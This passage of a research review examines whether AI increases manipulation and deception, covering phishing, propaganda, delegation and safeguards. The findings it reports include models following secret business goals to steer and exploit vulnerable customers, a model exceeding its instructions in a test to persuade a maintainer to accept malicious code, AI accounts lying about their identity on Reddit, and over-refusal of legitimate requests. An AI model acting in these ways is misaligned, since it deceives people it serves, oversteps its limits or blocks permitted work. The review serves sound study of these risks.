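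This is fairly close to drafting help, because a person invented each lie and the AI only reworded it. However, the people it was compared with were paid by the hour to rewrite a stranger's story, and someone with their own money or freedom at stake might try harder.

#### Ordinary polishing

Pfründer and colleagues also had the model paraphrase the same stories without mentioning deception, and the classifier then labelled 35.4% of the lies as true. The model paraphrased each story only once, so the fair comparison is with its first attempts when told to deceive, which succeeded 53.8% of the time. The instruction to deceive therefore added about 18 percentage points to the success rate of paraphrasing alone.

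Some of the 35.4% is probably a statistical artefact. The researchers used only stories that the classifier had labelled correctly with at least 80% confidence. A few of these must have received such extreme scores partly by luck, and almost any rewording would bring them back towards the middle. But the true stories were selected the same way, and plain rewriting lowered the classifier's confidence in them by only 1 point, compared with 32 points for the lies. Luck alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference, so polishing probably does make text look more truthful, at least to this classifier.

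This means a liar may not have to ask for help with lying. Someone who has invented a burglary for an insurance claim could ask an assistant to tidy up the description, and the assistant would have no reason to refuse.

The same polishing might also help honest people whose stories sound false, but the experiment can't show whether it does because it left out every story that the classifier had misjudged.

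#### Whether human readers fall for it

A lie that fools a classifier may not fool a person. *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere, 2025) tested both classifiers and people, using stories from the same collection. When asked directly how truthful a story was, people couldn't tell the lies from the truths even before any AI rewriting. True stories tend to contain more detail, and people did somewhat better when they rated only how detailed each story was, scoring true stories 0.30 standard deviations higher than lies.

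In the second experiment, GPT-4o rewrote the lies for a particular target. The table shows how well a simple classifier and people who rated detail could then tell the lies from the truths.

| Target of the rewriting | Gap in detail ratings, in standard deviations | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People looking for detail | −0.04 | 63% |
| The classifier | 0.36 | 51% |

Each version fooled its own target but had almost no effect on the other target. The 90.6% success rate against a classifier is therefore a poor guide to how many human readers the same lies would fool.

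AI can't add much to a lie that readers already believe. In the first experiment by Kleinberg and colleagues, people who judged truthfulness directly rated unaltered lies as truthful as true stories. They rated AI-polished lies only about half a point higher than true stories on a scale from 0 to 10.

AI's help probably matters more when the recipient has a better method than intuition for detecting lies, as an insurer or a tribunal might. But an insurer can call and ask questions, and the liar would then have to remember details the AI had added to the story. These experiments used written text and didn't test this.

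### Propaganda and phishing

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein et al., 2024) reports an early test of people and AI producing deceptive material together. GPT-3, a model from 2020, wrote articles making the same claims as real foreign propaganda. These articles were persuasive on their own. They were more persuasive when a person improved the instructions or selected the best results, and under some conditions they matched the original propaganda. Newer models write much better, so a person would probably have less to add now. The experiment didn't include honest articles for comparison, so it doesn't show whether propagandists gain more from AI than, say, health campaigners do.

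The low cost of AI writing may matter more than its quality. According to Jones and Bergen, researchers speculated in 2023 that it would make existing propaganda campaigns more ambitious and attract groups that had never run one.

The clearest evidence that AI makes deception cheaper comes from phishing, the use of fraudulent emails meant to get someone to click a link or hand over information. In *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) sent simulated phishing emails to 101 volunteers.

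| Who produced the email | Recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary scam emails, not personalised | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI alone | 54% |
| AI, with people checking and editing | 56% |

Experts using AI did about as well as experts without it, but with only about 25 recipients in each group, the true difference could be more than 20 percentage points in either direction. A formatting error also affected 11 of the 24 expert emails. Those 11 had a click rate of 72%, which implies a rate of about 38% for the other 13. The experts' usual performance may therefore be lower than the table suggests, which would leave more room for AI to help them.

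The large gap between ordinary scam emails and the rest doesn't measure what AI adds to a beginner's skill, because the ordinary emails were generic, while the AI tailored each of its emails to one person. A patient beginner could have done some of that tailoring without AI.

AI cut the time a person needed to research a recipient and write a phishing email from more than half an hour to less than three minutes, spent checking and editing the AI's work. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation could make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable.

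The click rates may be unusually high because the volunteers had signed up to receive marketing emails for a study. A click is also only the first step in a fraud, and some who clicked might have become suspicious before handing over anything valuable.

Recipients can also use AI to spot suspicious emails. In a separate test by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 97% of 381 emails correctly and flagged none of the 18 legitimate ones as suspicious. But with so few legitimate emails, the test could easily have missed a false alarm rate high enough to annoy people in daily use.

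### Does AI make people more willing to cheat?

AI could increase manipulation without making anyone better at it, if people are more willing to cheat through a machine than in person. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a die-rolling task. Participants saw ten rolls and earned 1 cent for each spot reported, so they could earn more by exaggerating. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a simple program that reported for them.

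| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data for the program to learn from | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions make cheating feel less like lying, because someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to tell the program to report a die roll of two as a six.

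The design may exaggerate the effect of the dial. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so a participant who chose carelessly would probably be classified as dishonest. But the main findings held when the researchers analyzed the numbers reported instead of classifying people as honest or dishonest, so the classification can't fully explain them.

People usually ask chatbots for help in words, and written instructions led to much less cheating than the dial did. About 25% of participants who wrote instructions for an agent said they asked for some dishonesty. In the die task, participants didn't clearly ask for more cheating from an AI than from a human agent. In a second task, reporting income for tax, they intended the AI to declare 83% of their income and a person to declare 85%.

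Human and AI agents differed much more in how often they obeyed. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though they earned more by complying. The AI models, from 2023 and 2024, carried out about 60% of such instructions in the tax task and 95% in the die task. A dishonest manager might now be able to get false product reviews from a chatbot without finding an employee willing to write them.

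These tasks involved misreporting numbers for small sums of money, and nobody had to persuade anyone. The findings probably apply more to delegation than to drafting help, because people see any lie in a draft before sending it but may never read what the AI said in a conversation they delegated. People who delegate can also state only a goal, such as getting a refund, which is about as vague as the dial. The AI may then use some manipulation without being asked to, as happened in the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues.

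An assistant might also suggest dishonesty to someone who hadn't considered it. For example, a jobseeker might accept an assistant's suggestion to round eight months of experience up to a year. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) describes an experiment in which advice to be dishonest increased lying about as much when it came from an AI as when it came from a person. Advice to be honest had no noticeable effect.

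Many people seem uneasy about handing over such tasks. After trying the die or tax task both ways, 74% of participants in the study by Köbis and colleagues said they would rather do it themselves in future.

### Do deceivers gain more than honest persuaders?

AI might help deceivers more than honest people, for two reasons. Arguing for something you believe is false is harder, and a fluent draft could remove that handicap, as the experiments with true and false answers hinted. Polishing may also improve an invented story more than a true one, because a true story often sounds true already.

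On the other hand, most lies don't need much help to fool human readers. Some assistants also refuse openly dishonest requests, which slows a deceiver down even if a more innocent-sounding request would succeed. And in the trust game, honest and dishonest messages increased by similar proportions with AI. It was the only one of these experiments to measure both kinds of message with and without AI.

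The best guess is that AI improves a typical deceptive message about as much as a typical honest one, and that it helps people who lie badly more. This conclusion is weak because Röttger and colleagues measured how much AI helps writers who express their real opinions, but nobody has measured how much it helps writers who are trying to mislead.

Deceivers may still benefit more from being able to send so many messages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one scam email in 2,000 brings in £400, so that each email earns 20p on average. If writing one takes £5 worth of someone's time, the scam loses money. If AI reduces the cost to 1p, the scammer makes 19p per email and can profit by sending a million. A charity can write appeals just as cheaply, but unlike the scammer it needs to keep people's goodwill, and it would soon lose its regular donors if it sent them ten appeals a day.

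## Do these effects appear outside experiments?

Outside experiments, AI has clearly helped people produce more propaganda and has probably made it cheaper. There is little evidence so far that it has made propaganda more convincing or changed the result of an election. Fraud may be different, because a scam can succeed with only a few victims.

### How long the effects last

The follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues tracked people for longer than any earlier study of persuasion in conversations with AI. In September 2026, 2,782 of their recipients rated the same policy proposals again, typically about ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' effect had almost disappeared. The AI's lead over human persuaders had fallen from 5.6 pp to 1.5 pp (interval 0.5 to 2.4).

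People from the fundraising study received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation and again chose how much to give to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. The AI's lead over the canvassers fell from 14.7p to 1.4p (interval −2.2p to 5.0p).

A single conversation therefore matters mostly for decisions that people make soon afterwards. If a campaign has a chatbot talk to voters in January, the conversations will probably have little effect on the vote in November, but the same conversations in the week before the election might still affect some votes. That these effects fade does little to protect people from fraud, because a bank transfer takes only minutes.

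Some effects last longer. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, mentions an earlier experiment in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Perhaps people who give up a conspiracy theory rarely hear anything that would restore their belief, whereas people who form a new opinion about taxes soon hear the opposing arguments.

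Nobody has tested whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect. Suppose someone has one conversation a month, each moving them by 12 points, and a third of any shift remains a month later, as it did among American voters. Their total shift would be 12 points after the first conversation, 16 after the second and 17.3 after the third, and would never exceed 18. Just before each new conversation, it would be no more than 6. On these assumptions, repetition would maintain a moderate effect but not build up a large one.

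Real conversations could be less persuasive if the AI has already used its best arguments, or more persuasive if people remember an argument more easily the second time they hear it. A persuader who lies may also lose credibility with repetition, as Claude seemed to when it argued for wrong answers in the quiz study.

### Getting people to listen

An AI that persuades most of the people it talks to has little influence if few people will talk to it. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that used a chatbot to text with voters. Only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. That is 170 to 340 long conversations for every 100,000 voters targeted.

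An hour is a demanding standard, since conversations with debaters and canvassers usually lasted less than 15 minutes. But even if the chatbot had moved every voter who replied by 10 points, the average shift across all 100,000 would have been 0.17 points.

*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. It cites the large UK study of AI persuasion, in which a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single written message. That advantage disappears quickly if people won't reply. If a conversation is one and a half times as persuasive as a message but only 1.7% of voters will have one, the message has the same total effect if 2.6% of voters read it.

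Hackenburg and colleagues make the same point about online content in general. Some posts reach thousands of times as many people as others, but posts don't differ that much in persuasiveness, so a campaign may gain more from a larger audience than from better arguments. They add that platforms may check who is behind an account, which would make it harder for AI to reach people.

The cost of reaching people also limits how much money AI can save. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, with this cost included, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI and $100 with traditional methods. A campaign with $1 million would persuade between 13,000 and 21,000 voters with AI, instead of 10,000. This would be a worthwhile gain, but far smaller than the fall in the cost of writing the messages.

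Linch, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, estimates that AI's overall ability to influence people is between that of an ordinary person and a typical professional. This estimate is compatible with AI beating champion debaters because it covers a much wider set of skills, including attracting attention and building relationships. The debaters and canvassers competed with AI only at persuading people who had already agreed to talk.

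#### What the midterms can show

Tadepalli also argues from the election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that. Republicans lost heavily, and in key races the polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli reasons that if the ads had been changing minds, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted.

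The results make a very large effect unlikely. But they can't rule out a small one, because Republicans might have lost by more without the ads, and polls that are wrong by four points can't reveal an effect of one point. The ads were also one-way messages, while AI's clearest advantage over people in persuasion has been in conversations.

### What the public record could miss

Covert persuasion is hard to count because the most successful operations may be the ones nobody exposes. AI companies can monitor only their own services, so they can't see what someone does with an open-source model on a private computer. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that the FBI, the State Department and the US cybersecurity agency CISA have cut the offices that shared information about foreign influence with companies.

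One covert test suggests AI can persuade people who don't know they are in a study. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran accounts that posted comments written by GPT-4o on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Linch reports that the accounts changed minds more successfully than about 98% of the forum's users. When OpenAI had contractors rate the same model's arguments for that forum, they ranked it above only about 78% of the human writers.

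The AI also lied about who it was, posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The study had no honest version for comparison, so we can't tell whether the lies helped. The forum's users had asked for counterarguments, so the AI didn't have to get people to listen.

Romance fraud avoids that problem too, because people on dating sites want someone to talk to. Anthropic, which makes Claude, included a romance-scam bot among its case studies of misuse (Anthropic, 2025), and its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions a network of fake dating apps meant to defraud users. A scammer could make a lot of money from a 1.7% reply rate, which would disappoint a candidate who needs half the vote. Tadepalli's essay covers only politics and social media, so its conclusion doesn't extend to fraud.

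Campaigns have also had little time to learn to use this technology, since several of the models that beat the debaters and canvassers came out in 2025 or 2026. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) accepts that AI's influence is within the human range today but thinks it could soon exceed that range. Better arguments alone wouldn't solve the problem of getting people's attention, but an AI that became much better at attracting it or at forming relationships might. No field evidence yet shows an AI doing this.

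### What manipulators have used AI for

Companies and official bodies have documented many attempts to manipulate people with AI. These cases involve people using AI as a tool, so they are more relevant to uplift than most of the experiments are. The table shows four influence operations that Anthropic says it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

| Operation | What people used Claude for | How far the content spread |
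|---|---|---|
| A commercial platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia | Targeting voters in all 222 constituencies, managing about 1,000 fake accounts, rewriting news and inventing allegations | Several platforms, with no sign that real communities took it up |
| Workers producing content for Russian state media | Articles, headlines and broadcast scripts | The outlets' existing audiences; one matching post had about 2,000 views |
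| Three Iranian state-aligned propaganda bodies | Campaign plans, false personas and posts in several languages | Several platforms, including channels aligned with Iran's Revolutionary Guards |
| One person in Bangladesh | At least 1,500 fake headlines and 300 false stories | Several channels, with no evidence of a wider audience |

The person in Bangladesh was clearly trying to deceive people. They aimed the stories at rural viewers with limited literacy and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake." One custom program requested the stories in batches and another scheduled the videos, so the operation needed very little human work.

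Some of the activity involved faking popularity rather than persuading people by argument. Operators of the Malaysian platform could choose how many artificial views a post should receive, and one request was for a million views for the prime minister's account.

The Russian case fits the argument that exposure matters most. Those workers already had newsrooms, Telegram channels and a broadcaster to publish what they wrote, while someone running a thousand fake accounts still has to find real people to read the posts.

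Anthropic's evidence is mainly about reach. Like OpenAI, it uses the Breakout Scale, which rates from one to six how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. It gave the Malaysian platform a two and the Iranian and Bangladeshi operations a three. According to Tadepalli, none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report scored above two, and many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Even a high score would show only that many people saw the content, not that they believed it. The companies also choose which cases to publish, and may catch careless operators more often than careful ones.

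*What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists other reported uses. State-linked groups have used AI to create false identities and get hired as IT workers by Western companies, and extremist groups have used it to expand their recruitment. AISI warns that such examples don't show how effective the influence is. Anyone hired under a false identity has deceived the employer, but we don't know how much the AI helped.

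AISI also describes a model that went beyond its instructions during a cybersecurity test and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. This was the AI's own attempt at manipulation, so it doesn't show that AI makes people better manipulators.

### Better text, more text or cheaper text?

AI could help a propagandist make each article more persuasive, produce more articles, or spend less on each one. These gains are easy to confuse, since a site that publishes twice as much for the same money may look more powerful even if each article is only as persuasive as before.

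A fake American news site called DC Weekly offers the best chance to separate them. It belonged to a Russian-linked influence operation and switched to AI in September 2023. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analysed 22,889 of its articles from before and after the change. The site had mostly copied other outlets' stories word for word, but after the switch it used an OpenAI model to rewrite them with a particular slant. The researchers could date the switch partly because one of the first rewritten articles included a notice that GPT-3 had generated it.

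#### More text

DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day after it adopted AI. Output had slowed in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues compared against the busier period before the slowdown, which makes the estimate more cautious. They can't rule out other causes, such as new staff, but AI is a likely cause because the site used it to rewrite articles and to score whether they were worth using.

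The site also covered a wider range of subjects. Wack and colleagues measured this partly by how many topics each article combined, which isn't quite the same as the range of the whole site. A clearer sign is that the site could now use mainstream stories and translated Russian ones, because AI could add the slant they lacked.

#### More persuasive text

To test persuasion, the researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten after. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

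AI therefore let the site publish more without any clear loss of persuasiveness, but it didn't make the articles more convincing. The older articles were hard to improve on because the propagandists had copied them from professional writers. A propagandist who writes badly in English might gain much more from AI. The model was also several years behind today's, and the two sets of articles covered different events, so the test can't exclude a modest gain or loss.

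The best field evidence that AI makes text itself more persuasive comes from consumer complaints, and most of those consumers were presumably honest. There is no comparable evidence about people who use AI to deceive. The covert Reddit test comes closest, but the AI wrote those arguments, so the test shows what someone might gain by having AI write for them rather than help them with their own writing.

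#### Cheaper text

Wack and colleagues didn't know what DC Weekly spent, so their study can't show directly that AI made its articles cheaper. Other evidence suggests that AI does make such material cheaper to produce. Anthropic says that the Russian workers produced as much as a whole editorial team normally would. For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed people in Taiwan and India who create or counter such material, and found that efficiency was a bigger concern than convincing fake videos.

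Some evidence also supports the early prediction that cheap AI writing would attract new propagandists. C. Shawn Eib, who leads investigations at the disinformation-detection firm Alethea, told Axios that AI has made it affordable for many more firms to sell influence services. His firm benefits when clients worry about such services, but the Malaysian platform is an example of what he describes.

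#### What the extra articles were for

The rewritten articles may not have needed to persuade anyone. DC Weekly also helped spread more than a dozen invented stories, including one that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated that story. Wack and colleagues think the site's ordinary articles served mainly to make it look like a real newspaper. AI could therefore have helped the deception by supplying those articles, even if it did not make the invented stories more convincing.

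## Can an assistant help people persuade without helping them manipulate?

An assistant that helps people persuade can only partly avoid helping them manipulate. It can refuse openly manipulative requests and avoid inventing facts, but an honest person and a manipulator often ask for the same thing in the same words.

Suppose the charity's fundraiser types, "Write a short letter reminding donors that our appeal closes on Friday." The letter is a useful reminder if the appeal does close on Friday, but if she made the deadline up, it is the falsely urgent letter from earlier. The request doesn't show the assistant whether the deadline is real, or whether the letter will reach someone with money to spare or someone who needs it for rent.

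Developers can train an assistant to refuse suspicious requests, hold it to accurate claims, or change the drafts it produces. Alternatively, they and others can try to protect the people who receive the messages.

### Refusing manipulative requests

In an early test of refusals, *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 472 unethical persuasion tasks, such as financial scams, with another AI playing the target. Most of the models did not refuse consistently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of the tasks, but in those it accepted, it used tactics such as deception and emotional pressure more than most of the other models did. The comparison of tactics is shaky because each model had accepted a different set of tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also judged which tactics the models used.

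More worryingly, in 100 tasks with ethically neutral goals, Claude's score for guilt-tripping rose from 0.70 to 1.28 on a scale from 0 to 2 when the researchers told it about the target's emotional weaknesses. A conversation that someone delegates to an assistant can therefore become manipulative even if the request was acceptable, so refusing bad requests at the start would not prevent this.

Those models are all old now. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) tested newer ones on 600 statements, from harmless opinions to incitement to violence. Many models that always refused to help with a crime directly were willing to persuade someone else to commit it. The team repeated the test in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (2026). This time, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for the most extreme statements, while Gemini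 3 Pro argued for nearly all of them. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had done so 35% of the time.

Developers can evidently train models to refuse such requests, but progress isn't automatic. Even GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15% to 20% of requests about conspiracy theories or weakening human control of AI. The test also measures what a model will argue for, not how it argues, so a model that refuses to recruit for terrorists may still write a charity appeal that guilt-trips donors.

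In *DeflectBench*, Kanke (2026) asked four models to write replies that dodge a claim by attacking the speaker, changing the subject or pointing to someone else's wrongdoing. The set-up resembles drafting help.

| Model | Refused | Wrote the reply and named the trick | Wrote the reply with no label or disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 33.0% | 14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.3% | 51.2% | 0.3% |
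| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.3% | 19.3% | 79.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.1% | 31.4% | 68.9% |

Refusals depended far more on how the request was worded than on whether the claim was true. The average refusal rate was 27% for true claims and 25% for false ones, so the models were about as willing to help someone dodge a true claim as a false one. But rewording a request could move one model's refusal rate from nearly 100% to nearly zero. When the models answered an innocent-sounding request, they usually named the trick they were using, which would help a student, but a manipulator could delete the label before sending the text.

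Refusals of this kind mainly stop people who say what they are doing. That may still be worthwhile, since some would-be manipulators are careless or easily discouraged, but the refusals also stop candid people with decent purposes. GPT-5.5 refused every request that named one of these tricks and mentioned a political campaign, so it would also refuse such a request from a campaign worker preparing for an opponent's evasions.

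#### When a business sets the goal

A business that puts an AI adviser on its website is delegating the persuasion of its customers to the AI. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models in this role with 540 invented decisions. They first recorded which of two options each model recommended on its own, then secretly told it to promote the other.

In one case, an airline customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a hidden goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, the model gave the customer's tight finances as a reason to choose the voucher.

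Fourteen of the 15 models followed the hidden goal. The table shows how often nine open-source models steered customers towards the business's choice.

| Instruction from the business | Replies that steered the customer |
|---|---|
| No goal | 13.9% |
| Promote this option | 54.1% |
| Promote it; management and the legal team have approved this | 62.5% |
| Promote it; the assistant earns points if it succeeds | 69.3% |

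Most of this steering was ordinary sales talk, but some of it exploited what customers had revealed. When the models had a goal, a customer saying that money was extremely tight increased the share of exploitative replies by 10.4 percentage points more than a customer saying that money was no problem.

GPT-6.1-sol was the exception. It steered customers in at most 2.1% of replies under any instruction, which shows that a model can resist. But it hardly promoted the business's choice at all, even through honest sales talk, so it didn't separate persuasion from manipulation either. The goals in this study always went against the model's own advice, and it might promote a product more if it would have recommended that product anyway.

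### Allowing only accurate claims

An assistant can follow a rule against false claims without guessing what the user intends. Such a rule made GPT-4o much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, and it should hinder honest persuaders little, since false claims don't seem to work better than true ones.

But an assistant can check only what is publicly known. It may know that planes don't spray mind-control chemicals, but not whether a charity's appeal closes on Friday, a tenant's wall is damp or a burglary took place. Many everyday lies are about the liar's own circumstances, and an assistant that treats what the user says as true will repeat them in what it writes.

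The guilt-inducing letter and the selectively true letter would also pass, because neither has to contain a false statement. A stricter rule could require the assistant to include important facts that favour the other side, but the fundraiser could get around it by not telling the assistant about the charity's overheads. The rule would also be unreasonable if applied everywhere, since nobody expects a job application to list the applicant's failures.

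### Changing the draft

Developers could instead change the drafts everyone gets, so that honest users don't mislead readers by accident. Röttger and colleagues tried this in two further studies, focusing on AI's tendency to make writers seem more politically extreme. Writers disliked this effect, rating its acceptability at 35 out of 100 on average, compared with 81 for seeming clearer.

Researchers first tried warnings in a study of 669 writers. Some writers had to acknowledge a pop-up notice before editing the AI's paragraph and again before choosing between it and their own. One notice said that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often writers edited the AI's text or preferred it to their own.

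The next study, with 769 writers, tested a 113-word instruction telling the AI to preserve the writer's position. Without it, the AI's paragraphs made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme than their own paragraphs did. With it, the gap was 6.2 points, but the reduction could be due to chance (p = 0.08). A larger study might find that the instruction helps a little.

Selecting among drafts worked much better. The AI wrote several paragraphs, and software trained on readers' ratings predicted what position each would appear to take, then picked the one closest to the writer's own paragraph. This reduced the exaggeration by 54.6%, to 3.4 points.

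Writers liked the selected drafts less, probably because selection also removed changes they wanted. They preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. AI still made writers seem more confident and clearer, but both effects shrank by about 27%. Readers who find a writer extreme also tend to find them confident (r = 0.60) and clear (r = 0.52), so it is hard to reduce one impression without reducing the others.

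Seeming extreme isn't manipulation, and nobody tested whether the selected drafts were less persuasive. But the same problem could easily arise with manipulation. If a draft works partly because it makes a hesitant writer sound certain, a more faithful draft will probably persuade fewer people. Röttger and colleagues point out that developers have little incentive to offer a tool that users like less.

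The method also depends on users wanting to represent their views faithfully. Someone who wants to sound more certain than they are can ask for that or switch to another assistant. Developers could train similar software to avoid writing drafts with false urgency or guilt trips, but users could still ask for those tactics or switch assistants.

### Protecting the recipient

Another possibility is to leave the assistant alone and help recipients defend themselves.

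#### Labels

Labels that say AI wrote a message are the simplest option. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies which found that such labels don't reliably reduce a message's influence. In the election experiments, voters also changed their views even though they knew they were talking to an AI.

Labeling text as AI-written would be a poor way to limit manipulation even if the label did reduce the text's influence. It would weaken an honest tenant's letter as much as a scammer's, because it shows who wrote the text, not whether the text is manipulative. A scammer could also copy the text into an email and leave out the label.

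#### Detectors

Software that looks for manipulation could be more precise. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors to judge whether a reply exploits a customer's vulnerability. The detectors classified 79% of replies correctly, while AI models without special training averaged at most 62%. The trained detectors did worse on kinds of vulnerability that weren't in their training data.

The test used equal numbers of exploitative and other replies, which makes the detector's 79% accuracy look more useful than it is. If only 50 of every 1,000 real replies were exploitative, and the detector classified 79% of each kind correctly, it would catch about 40 of the 50 but also flag about 200 of the other 950. About five in six warnings would be false alarms, and people would probably learn to ignore them.

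Detecting manipulative language also differs from detecting influence. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice on topics such as loneliness or investing. In some conversations, the AI had a hidden aim, such as making the person more dependent on it. They then scored every conversation with detection methods from four earlier projects and compared the scores with how much people's beliefs had changed.

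Eight of the nine scores had almost no correlation with belief change (between −0.05 and 0.04). The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.137, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in belief change. The correlations may be weak partly because the outcome measure counted movement in either direction, including changes people might have made anyway. AI models asked to predict belief change directly had correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5, but they were also given each person's starting belief. That helps because people who start near one end of a scale have more room to move towards the other.

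Shen and colleagues stress that detectors can still be good at identifying tactics, which is their purpose. A company might reasonably want to stop its assistant from writing guilt trips, even ones that fail. But a low score doesn't mean a message is harmless, and a company that removes flagged phrases can't assume it has reduced the AI's influence.

#### Training people

Fan and colleagues tried to make people harder to persuade. Some of their 274 participants spent about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training by predicting words, imitating good answers and choosing between replies. They also saw how AI can use emotional appeals. The others watched a video about the history of AI. Everyone then talked to an AI that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money for no particular cause or recommended a hotel.

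The lesson reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42%. If half of the participants would otherwise have agreed, about 37% would agree after the lesson. The interval for the reduction in odds runs from 4% to 65%, so the true effect could be tiny. Participants knew that no real money would change hands, and the researchers didn't test whether the effect lasted.

The lesson seems to have taught people to resist requests more than to judge them, because it made the charity and the hotel less persuasive as well as the request with no cause. Among those who agreed to pay, people who had taken the lesson promised more to the charity and less to the other solicitor, but the groups were small and the pattern may be due to chance.

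Teaching people about AI may also do little to protect them from manipulative messages written with its help, because someone who receives a polished letter from a landlord or a lover usually has no reason to think about AI.

### What developers' rules cover

A chatbot can manipulate its own user, or it can help that user manipulate someone else. Developers' rules and tests both treat these very differently. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured how 13 models treated simulated people who asked them for advice. GPT-5.4 manipulated them less than other models of similar general ability did, which suggests that more capable models don't have to be more manipulative. But a model that treats its user well might still write a manipulative message for that user to send.

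OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. The February 2025 version prohibits them from steering users towards an agenda of their own, whether by psychological manipulation or by hiding relevant facts. The section on influencing other people is much narrower. It prohibits models from writing political content that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group, but allows general political persuasion.

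Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. Claude may appeal to emotions when the appeal is accurate and relevant. These rules apply to Claude's own sincere statements, so writing a one-sided essay at a user's request doesn't break them. Whether Claude should help a user manipulate someone else depends on how much harm is likely.

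Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. This addition covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. A guilt-inducing charity letter falls far below that threshold. Google's separate policy on prohibited uses forbids fraud, scams and other deception by users.

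There is a reasonable case for stricter rules on how a model influences its own user than on how it helps that user influence others. The user relies on the model for advice and may not notice being steered, whereas someone who requests a letter knows what it is for and is responsible for sending it. But the letter's recipient never agreed to any of these rules, and cannot complain to a company they don't know was involved.

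### Does the EU's ban reach a writing assistant?

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the practice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

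That condition excludes a lot of manipulation. A reader who gives £100 because of an invented deadline has been deceived, but probably hasn't suffered significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues measured influence below this threshold, partly because small harms to many people might add up to a large harm to society.

The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotions as well as reason if it is open about its aims, gives relevant and accurate information and leaves people free to decide. The accurate letter would easily meet these conditions. The guilt-inducing one might too, since it includes all the facts and is open about its aim.

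Whether the ban covers a person who uses a writing assistant to manipulate others probably depends on the kind of help. The ban fits delegation best, because a chatbot that poses as a lonely widow and talks a man out of his savings is itself using a deceptive technique and causing significant harm. With drafting help, a person chooses and sends the words, so it is less clear that the AI system is using the technique. The ban fits coaching least, because the AI is absent when the manipulation happens.

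The Act's duties for people who use AI also don't apply to purely personal, non-professional activity, so they probably wouldn't cover someone who uses AI to draft messages to frighten a partner into staying. Other laws may still apply in that case, and fraud is illegal whether or not it involves AI.

Developers also have some responsibility, because under the guidelines they should build in safeguards against misuse they can reasonably foresee. But a general writing assistant that someone occasionally misuses is very different from a product designed to deceive, and the ban probably doesn't apply to both in the same way.

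### What tight limits would cost

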